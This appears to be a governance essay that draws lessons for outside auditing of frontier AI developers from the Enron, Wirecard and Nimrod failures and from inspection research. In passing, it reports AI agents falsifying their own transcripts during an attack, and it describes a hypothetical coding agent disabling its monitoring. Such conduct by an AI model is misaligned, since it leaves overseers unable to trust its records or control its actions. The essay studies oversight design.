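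Credit rating agencies had better access than almost anyone, because companies could show them information that investors didn't get. They could also threaten to withdraw a rating that Enron badly needed. But when Enron said it couldn't tell them how much its trading business earned, they accepted this. Analysts at Standard & Poor's did not read the annual statement to shareholders that named Fastow as the manager of LJM2. One of them told senators that the agency relied on the audited accounts and added, "We are not forensic accountants". All three main agencies rated Enron investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt.

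The pension manager TIAA-CREF had less access than Enron's auditor, but by 1998 the number of Enron's off-balance-sheet entities had persuaded it to avoid the shares in the funds for which it picked stocks. In March 2001 *Fortune* magazine asked how Enron made its money, and in May a small research firm, Off Wall Street, warned investors about falling profits in energy trading. All three sensibly treated public figures that were worrying or impossible to understand as a reason for caution, though none had uncovered the fraud.

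### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard processed card payments. Where it had no license, it claimed to work through partner companies, and said the money from this business sat in escrow accounts held by a trustee. By 2020 these accounts supposedly contained €1.9 billion. According to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023), that money did not exist, and neither did half of Wirecard's reported revenue. Its auditor, EY, had given the company clean opinions for more than a decade.

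Auditors normally confirm a bank balance directly with the bank. The *Financial Times* reported after the collapse that for about three years EY had not done this with a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold up to €1 billion, relying instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard itself. Wirecard later said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said that Wirecard was not their customer and that the documents showing the balances were false. EY then refused to approve the 2019 accounts, and within days Wirecard was insolvent.

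The *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had been betting against the company. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, and the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a small private body, could both have investigated. They shared responsibility for enforcing accounting rules, with FREP examining companies' accounts first.

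| Date | What people learned | How the checkers responded |
|---|---|---|
| January–February 2019 | The *Financial Times* reported suspected forgery at Wirecard's Singapore office | BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts, and banned new bets against its shares for two months |
| April 2019 | Wirecard published its 2018 results | EY approved the accounts, and BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists and several short sellers |
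| October 2019 | The newspaper published documents suggesting that much of the partner business was fictitious | Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit |
| April 2020 | KPMG could not verify the partner revenue for 2016–2018 or about €1 billion in escrow | Wirecard claimed that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulation |

KPMG reported that it could not establish whether the revenue existed because it had not received the evidence it needed. It did not prove fraud. In financial auditing, such a finding is close to a disclaimer of opinion, which EY could have issued years earlier. KPMG had the advantage of a narrow assignment to test published allegations, and it had not approved the earlier accounts. Wirecard's statement was literally defensible, which shows how easily a company can present a lack of evidence as good news.

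### Why BaFin and FREP did not stop it

FREP depended on companies' cooperation and could not search offices or compel witnesses. It had not finished its examination when Wirecard collapsed, about 16 months after BaFin's request. BaFin could take over an examination if it doubted FREP's work, but it needed to know enough about that work to have doubts. BaFin supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary but not the whole group, because it treated the parent as a technology company.

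ESMA (2020), the EU's securities markets regulator, found deficiencies in how Germany had supervised Wirecard's financial reporting. Its findings, as reproduced by EU Reporter, include poor coordination between teams inside BaFin. Confidentiality makes companies more candid with a supervisor, but strict confidentiality rules may have kept BaFin and FREP from sharing what they knew with each other and with other authorities.

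Better Finance (2020), a group representing investors, regretted that ESMA had not examined how BaFin dealt with the newspaper's warnings. An inquiry by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, covered more of this in 2020 and 2021. It heard that Munich prosecutors had passed on to BaFin Wirecard's claim that journalists were trying to extort money from the company. BaFin's most forceful action in the affair, which protected Wirecard's share price, was therefore based partly on a claim by the company under suspicion.

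Special investigators working for the inquiry also criticized EY for missing signs of fraud and relying on executives' assurances. In April 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, ruled that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies "of public interest", though EY could renew existing contracts, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. APAS also penalized five current and former EY auditors. The Irish Times reports that APAS did not decide whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. EY lost several large clients, which probably hurt it more than the fine did.

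### The same evidence, passed from hand to hand

In both cases, most of the evidence came from the company's managers. Enron's auditors, directors and rating agencies depended on what Fastow and his colleagues told them. EY and FREP depended on information from Wirecard, as did BaFin when it banned short selling of the company's shares. Each additional checker often just endorsed the same claim, even though it seemed to add confidence. The rating agencies treated Enron's audited accounts as fact, and investors then treated the ratings as a second opinion.

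Divided responsibility made these failures worse. A checker who defines the job narrowly can leave the main question to someone else, as Enron's chief risk officer did when he considered a deal's risks but not its fairness. BaFin supervised Wirecard's banking subsidiary and FREP examined accounts, but neither was clearly responsible for finding out whether a large listed company was a fraud.

Success also made the companies harder to question. *Fortune* had praised Enron before publishing doubts about it, and all 15 analysts who covered the company at major Wall Street firms were recommending its shares when its problems became public in October 2001. Many of those firms also wanted its investment banking business. Wirecard joined Germany's main share index in 2018 as a rare German technology company of international size. When a foreign newspaper and foreign investors attacked it, officials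 readily believed that the attackers were at fault.

Short sellers have a motive to spread false stories, and an authority that investigated all their allegations would waste a lot of time. BaFin was entitled to ask whether someone was manipulating the market, but it was wrong to act against the critics before anyone had independently checked the bank balances. It could have treated the short sellers' motive as a reason to verify their claim, which mainly required an answer from a bank.

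### What the reforms fixed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It bars accounting firms from selling many other services to companies they audit, including some that the SEC had tried to restrict in 2000. It also requires them to replace the partner in charge of an audit every five years. Directors on the audit committee now hire the auditor, and the SEC must review every listed company at least once every three years.

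The Act also ended self-regulation by American auditors by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Congressional Research Service (2003) describes as a private body under official oversight. The board's inspectors can ask why someone like Bass objected and why the firm overruled him. Under self-regulation, there was rarely a chance to ask this before a company had failed.

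These changes dealt well with Andersen's consulting fees, but companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the remedies for auditor payment remain relevant. A three-year cycle would not have caught Enron, because the SEC was already following one. The 2014 survey of audits at large financial institutions that Arndorfer and Minto cite shows that inspections have not made audits reliably good.

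Germany responded with the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act (FISG) of 2021. The Act fixed the divided responsibility and weak powers by ending FREP's role and making BaFin solely responsible for enforcing accounting rules from 2022, with powers to search premises and question people. It also requires listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, raises auditors' liability and restricts share trading by BaFin employees. The Act can't ensure that officials take unwelcome newspaper reports seriously, but BaFin would now find it harder to assume that another body was dealing with them.

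### Which mechanisms could recur in AI

The circular trust between Andersen and Enron's board could easily develop around a frontier developer. Suppose an outside evaluator tests the coding agent and accepts the developer's word that monitoring covers all of the agent's internal use. An external auditor confirms that the developer commissioned the evaluation and responded to its findings. The board committee reads both reports and approves the release, and a government official is reassured by the board's approval. All four have then endorsed the release without any of them checking the monitoring.

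METR's "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 suggests a way to find facts that nobody has verified. If every checker listed the facts it had taken on trust and named whoever it believed had verified them, someone could compare the lists. Any fact that every checker had assumed would need to be checked before the release. At Enron, such a comparison would have quickly shown that nobody was judging whether Fastow's deals were fair.

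A developer could also remove a difficult critic without dismissing the whole organization. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce lets OpenAI approve the staff Transluce sends. This is reasonable for security, but it could also be used to exclude a critic like Carl Bass. An evaluator could protect itself by reporting every rejection or removal of its staff directly to the developer's board committee, along with the reason given.

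Officials may be reluctant to challenge AI companies they regard as national champions. President Trump postponed signing an order on voluntary testing because he feared for America's technological edge. Authority over AI is also divided among a federal review that covers hacking, a state office that receives summaries of internal risks and a European regulator that examines compliance. Each could assume that another is watching a particular danger. The German case suggests that such bodies need legal permission to share confidential information before a crisis, because they may not know what to ask one another for.

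Short sellers will be less help. Several frontier developers are private companies or parts of much larger ones, so there is no simple way to bet against their safety claims. Anthropic's planned listing would change that for one of them. Even then, a short seller profits when the share price drops, and investors may not mind a danger that falls mainly on other people. Early warnings are therefore more likely to come from journalists and employees.

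### Where the analogy fails

The Enron and Wirecard frauds concerned facts that someone could check. The Philippine banks knew whether they held Wirecard's money. Enron's case was harder because Andersen often had to judge new kinds of transactions that no specific rules covered. But records showed whether Fastow managed LJM2 and whether anyone other than Enron would bear a Raptor's losses.

A bank could confirm whether Wirecard's cash existed, but no outside party can confirm whether an AI model would evade its developer's control next year, and the developer may not know either. Enron's managers hid things they knew, so an honest insider or a seized file could expose them. An AI developer can answer every question truthfully and still be wrong, as Anthropic was when it first told METR how training had affected a model's reasoning. Penalties for lying and rules on auditors' consulting fees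 do little to correct an honest mistake that the developer and its overseers share.

The records may also be less trustworthy than a company's managers. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of some of their own transcripts. A bank statement can be forged too, but an auditor can get a genuine one from the bank. If a model has altered the only log of what it did, the developer may unknowingly give an auditor a false record, and there may be no third party with a better copy. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping logs where the models can't change them.

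An auditor can check some claims about an AI model against records, as with a bank balance. These include claims about which version the evaluators tested, whether customers received the same one, how many tests staff ran and whether monitoring was switched on. The lesson of Wirecard applies directly to these claims, so the auditor should get the evidence from the system that produced it, not from the manager who wants the approval. A claim that the model is safe enough to release is a forecast, so an auditor can examine the reasoning behind it but can't confirm it from records.

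## Whether outside testing weakens developers' ownership of risk

Someone has to forecast whether an AI model is safe enough to release, and answer for that forecast. The developer's own staff are best placed to do this, but they may do less of the work if they know that METR or the UK AI Security Institute will test the model afterwards. Such a drop in a company's effort because someone else is also checking is called crowding out. It can happen without bad faith, since a head of testing with ten staff and twelve risks to cover would sensibly move people away from the risks that outsiders will examine.

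Adding an outside evaluator could leave the public less safe than before if it crowds out the developer's own testing and makes those tests worse. Correlated failure, where both sets of tests miss the same problems, makes the outside check less useful than it looks but doesn't weaken the developer's own tests.

### How a second check can let more flaws through

The following model is original and illustrative, with invented numbers. Suppose an AI system has a dangerous flaw. The developer catches it with chance e, which depends on how much work the developer decides to do. That work costs ke²/2, so each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last. Outsiders catch a flaw that the developer missed with chance q, and the developer then fixes it at no further cost. If both miss it, the developer loses L. Its expected cost is:

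ke²/2 + (1 − e)(1 − q)L

The cost is lowest when a little more effort costs exactly as much as the loss it prevents, which gives:

e = (1 − q)L/k

The better the outsiders are, the less the developer does. Now suppose that being caught by the outsiders also costs the developer something, F, perhaps through a delayed launch or bad publicity. Its best effort becomes:

e = [(1 − q)L + qF]/k

The table uses L/k = 0.8.

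| Share of the developer's misses that outsiders catch | Cost to the developer of an outside finding | Flaws the developer catches | Flaws that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsiders | – | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | Nothing | 40% | 30% |
| 75% | Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | Half as much as a missed flaw | 60% | 20% |
| 50% | As much as a missed flaw | 80% | 10% |

If the developer bears no cost for flaws that outsiders find, outsiders who catch half of what it misses lead it to halve its own effort, and 30% of flaws reach the public instead of 20%. Outside testing then improves safety only if it catches more than 75% of what the developer misses. When outsiders catch half, the developer's total expected cost still falls by a third, so it could sincerely welcome them even though more flaws reach the public.

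If an outside finding hurts the developer as much as a missed flaw does, the developer works as hard as it did when it tested alone, and only 10% of flaws escape. So the result depends more on what happens to the developer when outsiders find something than on how good the outsiders are. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 supervisory findings open when it failed, which shows that findings can have few consequences for years.

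Crowding out is also a greater danger at a careful company than at a careless one. A developer that would catch only 40% of flaws alone lets 60% through. If outsiders catch half of the flaws it misses, only 40% escape, even if the developer's own catch rate falls to 20%. In this model, adding outsiders can let more flaws through only if the developer would have caught more than half of them alone.

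More flaws escape when the developer overestimates outside testers than in any row of the table. If it believes they will catch 75% of the flaws it misses, it cuts its own detection rate to 20%. If they then catch only 25% of those flaws, 60% of all flaws escape.

The model leaves out much, including engineers' pride in their work and the possibility that they may learn from outsiders how to test better. The developer's loss, L, also excludes most of the harm to other people, so the developer may put in too little effort even without outsiders.

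*Banking Supervision and External Auditors* (Masciandaro, Peia and Romelli, 2019) models a supervisor who can see that few of a bank's operations are safe and sound, but can't tell whether the banker was lax or conditions were bad. The supervisor may hire an external auditor to help determine which. If the auditor reports that conditions were good, the supervisor concludes that the banker was lax and imposes a penalty. The prospect of such a report gives the banker a reason to work harder, provided the auditor is usually right and doesn't collude with the bank. An AI evaluator could likewise report how hard a developer had looked for a flaw, as well as whether the flaw was there.

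### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most likely during mid-air refuelling, and touched a very hot pipe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Since 2002, British rules had required military aircraft to have a safety case, a document that identifies anything that could cause a catastrophe and explains how to prevent it. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

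According to the review's summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the one that destroyed the aircraft, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. The ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge, signed off BAE's reports without reading them carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the reports without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave concluded that the ministry's team had "outsourced its thinking".

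This looks like misplaced trust, in which people cut their own effort because they overestimate someone else's. But Haddon-Cave also found other causes. Nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and the part of the ministry that supported aircraft in service was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Under those conditions, a team that had written the whole safety case itself might also have treated it as paperwork.

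The outsiders' role was also unusual, because BAE did most of the analysis itself instead of testing an analysis the ministry had already made. The Nimrod case is therefore a better warning against letting a contractor write a developer's risk assessment than against letting an evaluator test one.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. He said the case had been "entirely outsourced", but this is an overstatement, since the ministry's own staff rated the fatal hazard tolerable. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not alarmed anyone either, so asking the people who worked on the aircraft might not have exposed the danger.

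Haddon-Cave had heard the same complaint about railways. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, a senior inspector called the use of consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services and their regulator to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for the crews and engineers. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. Along with this in-house work, he recommended a stronger outside check, with military airworthiness put under an independent authority.

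### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, many investors bought securities backed by American mortgages because credit rating agencies had given them top ratings. Even specialists at UBS relied on the ratings. Analyzing thousands of home loans was slow and expensive, and the ratings were free to buyers.

Regulation, and not just laziness, encouraged the investors to rely on ratings. Rules on bank capital let banks hold less money in reserve against highly rated securities, so banks gained from a good rating whether or not they believed it. After the crisis, Congress told regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules.

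Unlike an AI developer, the investors also had not created the risk. They were more like a developer's directors, or a hospital choosing an AI system. A hospital may skip its own trial of a model because METR has tested it, even though METR tested for catastrophic risks and not for whether the model reads a drug chart correctly. Crowding out can therefore affect everyone who relies on an evaluator's report, even if the developer's staff work as hard as ever.

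### What happened after random inspections

Workplace safety offers better evidence than either disaster, because governments have chosen some inspections by lottery. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency picked some firms in dangerous industries at random to inspect. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 others from the same industries and regions. They found that inspections reduced injuries with no detectable job loss, as Levine told Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012).

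The researchers counted injuries using workers' compensation claims rather than the firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often tell firms to keep better records, which makes injuries seem to rise. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The researchers found some evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, and no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales.

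The inspections were random, but the comparison was not quite a randomized experiment. According to a US Department of Labor review with the same title, the researchers didn't know which firms had entered the lottery and lost, so they had to choose similar firms for comparison. The department rated the evidence that inspections caused the fall as moderate.

A larger federal study used a true lottery to choose which of 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that the chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries than those not chosen, over that year and the next three. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces and visited 24% of those not chosen within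 three years, which would have hidden part of the effect. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

Other research points the same way. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, pooled 12 studies and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a plausible range of 3% to 43%. Most of the studies were not randomized, and their results varied widely.

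These results are good evidence that companies don't generally relax after an outsider has checked them. But crowding out in the model happens before the check, when a developer expects outsiders to catch its mistakes. Firms in both groups knew that an inspector might come. Levine acknowledges that the method can't measure the effect of that threat, so it can't show how hard the firms would have worked without inspectors.

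### Penalties and publicity

Another study by Johnson comes closer to measuring the effect of expecting an inspection. When a fine exceeded a threshold of $40,000 to $45,000, the federal safety agency sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. Other companies within about three miles then had 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Most of these companies had not recently been inspected, but they had seen the consequences of a bad inspection for a neighbour. Johnson estimates that one press release prevented as many violations as 210 inspections.

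That improvement occurred only where unions were strong, probably because those unions could use the bad publicity to bargain for workers. The effect of publicity about an AI developer might similarly depend on whether customers, employees or officials can penalize the company for what they read. Researchers who can easily find another job have some of that power.

If the consequences of a finding matter as much as they do in the model, inspections with penalties should work better than those without. The Institute for Work & Health's *Health and safety inspections with penalties effectively reduce work injuries* describes a review of 43 studies that found strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when penalties follow, and strong evidence that they don't otherwise. Schubert and colleagues also report that high penalties make enforcement more effective but low ones don't.

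That would be a bad sign for the White House accord, which has no penalties. But the evidence is less settled than the institute's wording suggests. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013) found the effect of fines uncertain and the evidence on inspections generally low or very low in quality. Injuries may also fall more at fined firms because inspectors fine the firms with the most to fix.

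### Auditors who check internal controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a closer parallel to AI auditing. It requires managers of American listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, and requires external auditors of larger companies to give an opinion on those controls. The managers must therefore reach their own conclusion for the auditor to test.

Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) compares companies just above and just below the size limit that let small companies comply later. Those just above it reported their earnings more cautiously, which is the opposite of what one would expect if managers had left responsibility for problems to their auditors. Compliance also cost them money, and Iliev concluded that it reduced the market value of small companies overall. For American companies, however, the requirements for a managers' assessment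 and an auditor's opinion took effect together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an outside check from the effect of making managers do their own assessment first.

### Signs from AI developers

Nothing comparable exists for AI, where outside testing has grown alongside much larger changes in the models, the companies and the law. A few episodes suggest that outside scrutiny has prompted developers to do more.

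According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI extended its internal monitoring after METR reported weaknesses in it in October 2026. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes. OpenAI was already changing the monitoring during the review, so METR may not have caused the improvement.

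The corrections Anthropic made in 2025 after METR questioned its sabotage report also suggest that an outside check improved the developer's work. But Anthropic may have checked its draft less carefully because it expected METR to review it, in which case the number of corrections would overstate METR's contribution. Nobody outside Anthropic can know, because there is no comparison draft written without METR's review in mind.

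Anthropic's report on automated research is a more worrying sign, because METR probably wouldn't have accepted the report's conclusion without other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic may have found the question hard, and there is no evidence that it did less because METR was testing too. But a developer that was relying on outside testers would produce reports like this.

Cuts to internal safety teams would be another sign of weakened ownership if outside testing caused them. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. Jan Leike, who co-led the team and resigned that month, complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety. Internal effort fell, but Leike didn't attribute this to outside testing.

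Developers have also acted on problems without pressure from outside evaluators. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Sam Altman told Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI reacted so forcefully partly because of a recent incident. In the model's terms, OpenAI may have learned from the incident how large the loss from a missed flaw could be.

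In another case, an automatic check inside OpenAI found that the company had been breaking one of its own training rules for months, affecting at least seven released GPT-5 models, according to the newsletter Ninzaverse. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research reviewed the write-up before publication. Outsiders testing the finished models would have had great difficulty finding this training error. They have almost no chance of catching flaws of this kind that the developer misses, so a developer that cut its own checks could not rely on outside testing to find them.

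Developers could test fairly easily whether outside testing crowds out their own efforts. A developer could record how many hours its staff spend on each risk and see whether the hours fall once outsiders start testing for it. For minor model updates, it could also choose at random which ones outsiders will test, tell its own teams in advance, and compare how many planted flaws the teams find in each group. The teams would have to care about the result, and hours are a crude measure of effort, but such an experiment would measure crowding out directly, which the inspection studies couldn't do.

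### The developer's conclusion comes first

If crowding out comes from expecting someone else to do the work, a developer can limit it by finishing its own work before it learns what the outsiders found. For the coding agent that switched off its monitoring, the developer's team could write down, before the evaluator begins, that it expects the agent to interfere with monitoring in fewer than one task in 100, based on 200 test tasks, and that it hasn't tried tasks lasting more than a day. The secretary of the board's safety committee would keep the statement.

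The evaluator then finds interference in seven of 58 tasks, or 12%. The directors learn both that the agent has a flaw and that the developer's forecast was badly wrong. If the developer had predicted 10% and proposed a remedy, the same result would have confirmed that its staff understood the agent. Over several releases, the committee could count how many of the evaluator's serious findings the developer had already reported. This would give directors a rough measure of internal effort, much as the auditor gives the supervisor one in Masciandaro and colleagues' model.

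If a developer is penalized for every flaw that outsiders report, it has a reason to hide flaws from them, hire lenient evaluators or, where testing is voluntary, stop inviting them. It should therefore be penalized for the flaws it missed, but not for those it disclosed. A regulator or board committee can distinguish the two only if the developer's disclosures are dated.

Developers could game this by listing every danger they can think of, so that no finding would count as a miss. Requiring them to give an expected rate for each danger and rank the most serious ones would make that harder. If the evaluator is also writing its own list, both sides could submit theirs on the same day.

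### Outsiders test the claim

Outside test results should count against a release when they are bad, but good results should not fill gaps in the developer's own evidence. Under this rule, the developer first decides whether its own tests justify releasing the agent. If they don't, a clean report from METR can't compensate. A good outside result would still reassure directors and the public, but the developer would gain nothing by skipping a test because METR was going to run one.

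This rule duplicates work and takes up the time of scarce specialists. It also can't apply to every danger. The Frontier Model Forum, which holds that outsiders should complement internal work and not replace it, points out that developers may lack the data or expertise to test for some classified dangers. For example, a company can't assess alone whether its model reveals nuclear weapons secrets that its staff aren't allowed to know. In such cases, the company should state that it is relying on a government's test and describe what that test covered.

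When a developer hires specialists to design a test it couldn't design itself, its own staff should be able to explain the test and rerun it without the specialists. Otherwise the developer is in much the same position as the Nimrod team, which paid for an analysis it couldn't judge.

Haddon-Cave's advice to involve the people who operate the equipment also applies. The engineers who answer the monitoring system's alerts at night should help write the agent's risk assessment, since they know which alerts their colleagues ignore. But they may have grown used to those alerts, as people did to the Nimrod's fuel leaks, which is a good reason to have an outsider question them.

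### A named executive signs

Somebody with the power to delay the release should sign the developer's conclusion. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act already requires American chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports. At an AI developer, the signatory could be the executive in charge of research, who controls the staff and computing time that better testing would need. A head of safety who controls neither would be blamed for someone else's decisions about resources.

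A signature can be worthless, as QinetiQ showed when it signed off reports it hadn't read. The executive should therefore state which evidence they read, which objections their own staff raised and which risks they are accepting. The board committee should question the executive about this before the evaluator presents its results. An executive who can say only that METR found no serious problem hasn't taken ownership of the risk.

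Making an executive personally responsible could also weaken the developer's ownership of risk. An executive who fears blame may collect as many outside opinions as possible before signing, then point to them if something goes wrong. To prevent this, the executive should sign based only on the developer's evidence, before seeing the outsiders' results. If those results contradict the developer's evidence, the executive should have to withdraw the signature or explain in writing why it still stands.
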